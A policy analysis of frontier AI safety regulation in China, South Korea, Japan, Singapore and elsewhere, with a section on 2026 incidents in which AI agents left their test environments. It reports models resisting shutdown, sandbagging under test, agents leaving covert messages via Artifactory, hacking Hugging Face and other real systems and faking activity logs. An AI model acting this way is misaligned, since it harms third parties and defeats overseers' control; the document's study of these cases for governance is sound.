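The Framework mainly pairs risks with technical countermeasures, such as training a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them. It supports these with broader governance measures, including ethical reviews, shared databases of risks, supply-chain security and a national system for assessing AI safety. Version 2.0 sorts its practical advice by stage. It advises developers to make sure they can return to an earlier version of a model, organisations deploying a model to check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and operators to keep logs.

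An AI system's risk level determines how many safety measures it needs. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A customer-service chatbot for one shop would presumably be near the bottom, and a highly autonomous agent running a national power grid near the top. These factors are harder to measure than the computing thresholds in American and European texts, but unlike those thresholds they take account of how people use a system, as Newsom wanted when he vetoed SB 1047. Version 2.0 left each industry's regulators to adapt the levels. Ten days after releasing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

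Three of the additions in version 2.0 directly concern frontier models. Sheehan and Singer describe the risk and the proposed countermeasure for each.

**Catastrophic misuse.** Version 2.0 warns that extremists could gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles through AI systems that look up documents as they answer. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. The operator would also have to control which documents the model can search.

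Flaws in an open-source model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can use such a model to train malicious ones. The framework's only countermeasure is for developers to do more to assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. This measure does not address criminal use. The subject is awkward for China because its companies publish many of the best open-weight models and the government has generally supported them.

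**Loss of control.** Version 1.0 of the framework already considered the risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Version 2.0 recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggests but does not require "circuit breakers and one-click control". SB 1047 would have required a similar capability.

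Chinese specialists considered these changes important. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

### Version 3.0: from speculation to cases

Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 14 September 2026. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), reports that TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, and that it keeps the earlier method of classifying risks and matching measures to them.

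The main change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the evidence it cites. It refers to industry reports of models that refused to stop when told to and altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Other models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and hacked into real external systems, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust safety tests. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

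The new version also acknowledges more frankly that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that a developer cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models as well, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards and users cannot adjust them.

Chinese models are now capable enough for these warnings to apply to them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

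### Turning the advice into requirements

Chinese regulators can turn advice into binding standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025 some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect, but standards for frontier risks have developed more slowly.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese writing. A standard needs one before it can specify what a company should test. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by a state think tank on AI safety in industry, describes technical defences as still exploratory and evaluation as increasingly difficult. In September, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre,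 as saying that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. His remark suggests that the available tests are not yet adequate for GB/T 45654's requirement to inspect for backdoors.

Some Chinese companies have also made their own safety commitments. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, which cover measures such as red-teaming and data security. Like the White House commitments of 2023, these have no legal force.

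In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, the most specific official step of that year. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, but set no minimum standard for this, unlike the 90 per cent rule for chatbot answers.

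Other measures are still being prepared. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that in July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are mostly ordinary faults. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes a broader plan reported in November. The planned standards would apply from a model's development to its deployment and would partly address the danger of AI escaping human control. Unlike registration, these standards could cover models that a company has not yet offered to the public. The reports gave no timetable.

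## South Korea, Japan, Singapore and other Asian frameworks

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes a duty to manage the risks of the most powerful models. China has no statutory duty of this kind. Japan, Singapore and India describe many of the same safeguards in voluntary guidelines. Vietnam and Taiwan have passed general AI laws that do not single out frontier models.

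### South Korea's Article 32

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Most of the act promotes the AI industry or regulates AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending. Only Article 32 concerns frontier models. It is meant to prevent major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

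A company that the article covers must do three things:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life;
- set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The duty to reduce risks has no qualifier such as "reasonable", but the article also doesn't specify how far a company must reduce them. It does not mention model weights, shutdown, outside evaluators or withholding an unsafe model. Companies submit the report to the minister, whereas California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety frameworks, so Korean journalists and researchers have nothing comparable to read. In a legal study of the act, Kim and Hong (2026) point out that it uses "safety" in several provisions without defining it, which leaves the scope of the duty unclear.

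The ministry can supply some of the missing detail. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm briefing, describes four layers of rules: the act, an enforcement decree, ministerial notices on how to comply, and non-binding guidelines with checklists and forms. Under a September 2025 draft of the safety notice, a company would have submitted its first report within three months and then one every year. It would also have reported changes within a month and serious incidents within seven days. The seven-day deadline is less than half the time California allows, but more than twice the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois.

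The notice was still a draft seven months after the act took effect. On 24 August 2026 the Business Software Alliance, an international trade group, asked the ministry to postpone it until work on improving the act was finished. Until the ministry issues the notice, companies have to rely mainly on the guidelines it released in January. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* reports that the guidelines explain which systems and companies the duty covers, how to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, and how to monitor a system continuously.

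### Three conditions, and perhaps no models

The decree limits Article 32 to systems that meet three conditions at once, which the news site ZDNet Korea sets out in Kim (2026), *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*:

- training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- the system uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

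Of the three conditions, only the computing threshold resembles the American state laws. The other two narrow the duty further and are awkward to apply. A system that is cutting-edge in 2026 may not be in 2028, and could then fall outside the article even though it is just as capable of helping someone make a pathogen. A company would normally find out whether its system meets the condition about serious effects by doing the risk assessment. If companies judge this for themselves, one that expects its model to be harmless could decide that it has no duty to do the assessment.

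*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Yet CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations, all released before 2026. Either the ministry did not accept outside estimates or it thought the models failed one of the other conditions. Much more capable models have appeared since January, so the government's assessment may be out of date.

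Jie also reports that officials called the safety duty a world first. That claim is hard to support, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk and California's SB 53 were already in force.

### A small fine, not yet in use

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can investigate after learning of a possible violation of Article 32 or receiving a complaint, and can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. Only a company that disobeys the order can be fined, up to 30 million won (about $20,300). This is roughly a fiftieth of the maximum penalty for one violation in California, and equals about 20 days of New York's penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement.

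Large foreign companies with no address in South Korea must appoint a representative there, who submits the Article 32 results on their behalf. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), this applies to companies that had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won or AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, or that averaged more than a million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.

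An American company with two million daily users in South Korea might offer a model that meets all three conditions without assessing its risks or appointing a representative. The act would allow an immediate fine for failing to appoint a representative. The company could be fined for failing to assess the risks only if the ministry first ordered it to comply and it did not.

The company would probably have faced neither fine in 2026. The ministry has announced an extendable grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. This suits a law meant to teach companies what to do, but investigating after such harm has occurred is too late for a duty meant to prevent disasters.

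A corrective order could still matter more than the fine. A large company would not want to publicly defy a government over $20,000, and the ministry could require a proper assessment without proving that anyone had been hurt. It is less clear that the ministry could take a model offline, because the order has to address the violation, which in this example is a failure to assess the model.

### Criticism from both sides

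When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would harm their competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, 2025). The groups' criticism had some merit for frontier models, because the government could not name one that the safety duty covered.

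*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, calls the act's computing thresholds blunt and argues that regulators should judge how systems perform instead of demanding reports about process. The extra conditions in the decree partly answer the complaint about thresholds, since computing power alone no longer brings a system under Article 32, but they do not address performance. The act gives the minister no test for failing a poorly protected model if the company's report on it is complete.

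Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend South Korea's AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the conservative lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the government designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Officials could then regulate a dangerous model even if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, much as the EU's AI Office can. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require companies to limit an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Both bills were pending in August.

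Agents also make it harder to decide who is responsible. In November a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee criticised the act for not making clear which company owes which duty. The lawyer also said it lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system's actions cause an accident (Kim (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). For example, if a Korean start-up gives an American model access to its customers' bank accounts, the developer knows more about the model, while the start-up knows more about what the model can access.

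### Japan: a law without a list

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September, contains no safeguards for developers to adopt. It sets up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national plan and guidelines. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the act has no penalties. If AI infringes people's rights, the government can analyse the case and offer guidance or advice.

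Japan's government chose this approach because the country had been slow to adopt AI, and the government expected existing laws to deal with most harms. Fraud laws, for example, still apply when the fraudster uses a chatbot. Existing laws are less useful for dangers that appear before anyone commits an offence, such as a model that has learned to hide its abilities from testers.

For such dangers, Japan relies on its AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024. The guidelines have a separate list for advanced AI systems, meaning the most advanced foundation models and generative systems, with no computing threshold. It is based on the G7's Hiroshima code, which Japan led the G7 in drafting. Developers of such systems should, among other things:

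- test models before and after release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, with methods such as red-teaming;
- look for risks including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves;
- watch for misuse and vulnerabilities after release, and share information about incidents;
- publish what a model can and cannot do, along with their policies for managing risk;
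- protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data against hackers and insiders.

Japan's guidelines cover more of the safeguards in the EU Code than South Korea's Article 32 does, because they include outside testing and the security of model weights. But developers are not legally required to follow them. A Japanese court might consider the guidelines when deciding whether a company was negligent, but only after someone has been harmed.

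Government bodies have added technical advice. The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, has published guides to model evaluation and red-teaming, and its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) puts evaluation methods first among the institute's activities. In March 2026, after a month of public consultation, the communications ministry issued guidelines on technical measures to keep AI secure (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026). Unlike Article 32, these documents explain how a willing company can test and protect a model.

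### Singapore: frameworks for models and for agents

Singapore also relies on voluntary documents, but it updates them often and addresses AI agents separately. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, covers nine areas, including data, testing, security, incident reporting and alignment research. It proposes that developers publish standard information about each model's training data, test results, known risks and safeguards. It calls on companies to let outsiders report weaknesses before they cause incidents, and to report incidents in proportion to their seriousness. It also supports independent testing against common standards, but notes that these standards still need work.

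The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI followed in January 2026. It is mainly for organisations that use agents, which may not have helped train the underlying model. It recommends that they decide what an agent may do before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and tell users what they are responsible for. Specific measures include giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, introducing agents gradually and having a way to take a faulty one offline.

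A travel company could apply this to an agent that books flights. The agent might search fares freely but need a person's approval to spend more than a set amount, and it would have no access to payroll records. If it began making bookings nobody had asked for, staff could disconnect it without shutting down the underlying model for other users. Such controls limit the damage a badly behaved model can do, regardless of who developed it.

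SB 1047's shutdown duty fell on the developer, whereas Singapore's advice about taking agents offline is addressed to the organisation using them. That organisation is often better able to notice when an agent misbehaves and to know what will stop working without it.

### India, Vietnam and Taiwan

None of these three countries has a list of safeguards written for frontier developers.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a type of risk. They recommend human oversight, voluntary industry commitments and a national database of AI incidents, and they advise against a separate AI law for now.

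Vietnam's AI law has been binding since 1 March 2026, and its strictest duties depend on what people use a system for and whom it could harm. Providers of high-risk systems must have them assessed before use, manage their risks, keep records and make sure that people can intervene. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. A frontier model could come under these rules as part of a high-risk medical system, for example, but its power alone would not make it high-risk. Systems already in use before March 2026 have at least a year to comply.

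Taiwan's legislature passed an AI basic act in December 2025. The act sets out principles, including safety and accountability, and assigns most duties to the government, including developing a way to classify risks. It does not require developers of powerful models to adopt specific safeguards.

### What is compulsory

| Country | Main text | Measures relevant to powerful models | Grade of obligation |
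|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Risk assessment and reduction; incident system; report to the minister | Fixed steps, with no set standard; a disclosure duty for the report |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | Inside and outside testing; security of weights; sharing of incident information; published policies | Optional |
| Singapore | Frameworks for generative AI and for agents | Independent testing; incident reports; limits on agents; human approval; a way to take agents offline | Optional |
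| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Human oversight; incident database; industry commitments | Optional |
| Vietnam | AI law | Assessment before use, risk management and human control for high-risk uses; incident response and reports | Binding, but the strictest duties depend on use |
| Taiwan | AI basic act | None specific to developers of powerful models | None |

South Korea is the only one of the six that requires safeguards specifically for frontier models; China's compulsory checks mainly concern content. For now, South Korea and Japan differ little in practice, because the Korean government has suspended most enforcement and in January knew of no model that the duty covered. But South Korea can tighten its rules by issuing the notice and ending the grace period, while Japan would need a new law to penalise a developer.

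Australia may be the next country in the region to regulate frontier AI. In November 2026 its government announced plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies, and to create a dedicated regulator. In September, OpenAI had told the government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and a review concluded that the company had not disclosed enough. The government has not decided which companies the law would cover or when it would start.

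## Do lists of safeguards produce box-ticking or a useful floor?

Australia's planned law would add to a growing number of safeguard lists, although there is still little direct evidence that such lists make AI models safer. Critics expect box-ticking, with developers following the text without making their models any safer and spending time on paperwork that they could have spent on better protections. Supporters think the lists will set a useful floor by making careless developers catch up with careful ones and letting officials act against any that don't.

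Both claims can be tested. If lists lead to box-ticking, companies should report high compliance while accidents remain as common as before. If lists create a floor, the weakest companies should improve most, and regulators should be able to act on failures they could previously only criticize. Both could happen if the weakest companies improve to meet a list while the strongest cut back to its minimum.

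### Rules, principles and plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three ways to control a hazard. A government can tell firms which equipment or procedures to use, set a result that they must achieve, or make them study their own hazards and plan how to control them. Specific instructions work best when firms are similar, and required results work best when officials can measure them cheaply. Planning duties are for hazards where neither is true. In the meat industry, for example, inspectors cannot test every product for bacteria and plants differ widely, so American rules make each plant write and follow its own hazard plan.

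A safety framework is a planning duty of this kind. It suits frontier AI because catastrophic risk is hard to measure, although developers are similar to one another, which favours specific instructions. The theory therefore supports detailed rules for ordinary computer security and plans for dangers that are harder to measure, which is roughly how the EU Code divides them.

*From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, points out that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but can encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with principles, having regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and probably moving towards rules later. California has adopted only part of this approach. SB 53 gives developers plenty of freedom, but the agency that receives their reports cannot write rules.

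Companies can also arrange their activities around the wording of a law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion of the EU's AI Act. Some of the strategies it describes depend on whether an activity is within the Act's scope or exempt from some of its provisions. For instance, a company that used a new model for months in its own research might call the whole period an evaluation to benefit from an exemption for testing. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem with reporting. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to assess risks less carefully.

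### Evidence from other industries

Medicine offers one of the clearest tests of a mandatory list. Staff using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist confirm basic facts aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries for *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

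Ontario made hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported that their staff nearly always used the checklist. This is what we would expect if checklists led to box-ticking, since staff can read out a list without paying attention to it. However, three months may have been too short for habits to change, and the figures do not rule out a small reduction in deaths.

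The payment-card industry has a long list of security requirements for businesses that handle card data. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also assesses card security, found in its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* that only 28.6 per cent of businesses still met every requirement less than a year after passing an assessment. Verizon also reported that none of the breached businesses it had investigated in ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weak evidence that the list works, because most businesses without a breach had also lapsed, and an investigator who knows that a breach happened will look harder for a missing measure.

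The American retailer Target passed its security assessment in September 2013. Two months later, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million of its customers' payment cards. According to a 2014 report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, Target's software detected the intrusion and raised alerts, but the security team did not act on them. An assessor can check that a company has detection software much more easily than predict whether staff will respond to its alerts.

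Planning duties have a better record in at least one case. Fourteen American states made factories write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals, usually without requiring them to carry out the plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than comparable plants elsewhere, though the difference faded after about six years. One possible reason is that planning revealed cheap improvements, which the plants then used up. Frontier developers may find fewer cheap improvements, because safety testing often costs money and delays a release.

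Disclosure duties can also help. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that American disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. The estimate is based on identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009 and on differences in when states adopted the laws. The laws generally require a company to tell people when someone steals their data, even if no one has misused it yet. SB 53 does not require a report of stolen model weights until someone has been hurt, so California should expect less benefit from its reporting duty.

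Nobody will be able to run studies like these on frontier AI for a long time. There are too few developers to compare statistically, and the laws aim to prevent disasters that may never happen even if the laws didn't exist. The available evidence comes from companies' documents and individual incidents.

### What developers promise and what they do

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The draft therefore largely listed measures that some companies already said they took. This supports the floor argument, because a law can reasonably require laggards to adopt what several competitors have found workable.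 But it also means that the list would have changed little at the leading companies. The comparison covers only what companies wrote, not what they did or whether they complied with the law.

Companies' promises are often vague or incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so even a rule requiring companies to match the best practice in the industry would leave large gaps. Hardly any company put a number on how much risk it would tolerate.

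Voluntary lists also have an uneven record of compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments the first signatories made in 2023. The average score was just over 50 per cent. The average for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with strong but secret security would also have scored zero, so the study cannot show that these companies protected their weights badly. But outsiders could not check a promise that most of them had made, which is the problem SB 53's disclosure duties address.

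There is less evidence on whether legal duties have changed this. The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues came out a year after SB 53 passed but is mainly a guide to implementing the act, not a survey of compliance.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to check compliance. The watchdog could make its case only because SB 53 turned OpenAI's published framework into a legal commitment, which supports the argument that lists of safeguards provide a useful floor. But the dispute was about what the framework meant. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public did not learn whether officials thought the framework required the missing safeguards.

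### Agents that left their test environments

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the AI agents in these runs were supposed to work alone and offline. They found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a tool that supplied them with software packages, and on 26 May one of them used the tool to reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on a difficult hacking test broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A security alert led OpenAI to the activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

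Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had a warning like Target's. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how significant this was, so they rebuilt the tool and resumed the hacking tests.

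The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, but for a different reason. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. An older model kept attacking a company after recognising that its systems were real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

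The following table applies the main clauses to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, as if SB 1047 had become law and covered the model.

| Text | Clause | Would it have applied? | Effect of the testing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Report of a safety incident within 72 hours | Probably | None |
| SB 1047 | Ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Probably not | "Reasonable evaluation" is exempt |
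| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident within 15 days | No, according to state officials | Deception is exempt if the test was designed to provoke it |
| SB 53 | Duty to follow the company's own framework | Only if the framework promised relevant safeguards | None |
| EU Code | Report of a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days | Yes, on the Code's wording | The AI Act may exempt testing before release |

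SB 1047 would have given officials the strongest grounds to act, because it defined an incident broadly and made no exception for tests. The developer would still have had to accept, or the state would have had to prove, that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the hack.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it made the incident public the next day, so a report within 72 hours would have added little. The bill could have made more difference if the late-May observations had been enough to start the deadline. California would then have had a report about six weeks before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI could have argued that the observations were not enough, because unplanned internet access alone did not demonstrably make a disaster more likely.

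The state might also have argued that a hacking test with poor containment was not a "reasonable evaluation", which the California bill exempted from its ban on unsafe use. The shutdown requirement would not have helped much, because OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening.

SB 53 could cover the hack only under its clause on models that deceive their developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the clause's exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a month later that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. A state official had said on 10 August, before that report came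 out, that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Even if there was deception, the clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

Anthropic's incidents fit SB 53 even less well, because its models did not need to deceive anyone to get online. Under SB 1047, the misconfiguration might have counted as a critical failure of controls.

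The public learned about this mainly because the companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also limited the independent investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why the old rules did not prevent it.

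### The European Commission's inquiry

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the hack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because it involved an unreleased model and an internal test. He calls this gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation has dealt with the same problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial flights.

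There are several arguments against applying the exemption, but none is certain to succeed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. That would cover a model that OpenAI's engineers used for their work, but the argument is harder to make for a model that was being tested. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials rather than accidents. Anthropic's case may be different because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both became commercial products. If either was already on the EU market when it was tested, the exemption would be much harder to invoke.

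The Commission has acted while lawyers still disagree. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that it was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed a formal inquiry. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said that such requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

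On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission could avoid the narrower question of whether the companies had to report the incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

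Even if the exemption defeats the main case, the inquiry supports the claim that written duties make enforcement possible. A company can ignore an informal question from a government, but the EU can fine it just for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web. The inquiry does not yet show that the Code made anyone safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it a year before the July disclosures, and their agents still reached the internet.

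### Who should set the minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks companies should not write their own rules. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient", pointing out that several developers had already warned that their models might help people create biological threats. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Encode AI, cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed (ARI, 2026).

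The American Enterprise Institute, by contrast, would start with transparency. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that officials can enforce. This case depends on the law producing the information that later rules would need. The most important incident in SB 53's first year did not produce a mandatory report. Supporters can answer that California should widen the definition of an incident, which would still leave companies free to choose their safeguards.

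Another objection is that some required methods do not exist yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that the main duties in a federal framework OpenAI had proposed in June relied on tests, definitions and qualified assessors that did not yet exist. For example, there was no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI was speeding up its own development. Definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

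Khan was writing about OpenAI's proposal, but the government standards in ARI's letter would have the same problem. A regulator that had to set a maximum risk of loss of control in 2027 would probably choose a number nobody could verify, and companies would produce documents claiming to meet it. She considers transparency reports the easiest duty to introduce, because templates exist. Even these would need fixed contents, a schedule, a place to file them and someone to rule on disputed redactions. Otherwise each company would write its own rules, report on them and decide what to leave out.

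Some minimum safety measures require no new science. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before its tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal its mistake sooner. A law could require both, and an inspector could verify them without measuring how dangerous the model was. Such a rule would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which involved an open connection and basic hacking techniques.

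A rule that allowed approved tools might not have been enough for OpenAI, whose agents exploited previously unknown flaws in one such tool, Artifactory. A stricter rule could forbid test machines to connect to any system that is itself online. That would have closed the route through Artifactory, but researchers would have had to copy in all the software their agents might need. A rule written before 2026 would probably have allowed the tool, because few people expected AI agents to use it as a message board. Legislators can now cover this route in their lists, but they will need incident reports to learn about the next one.
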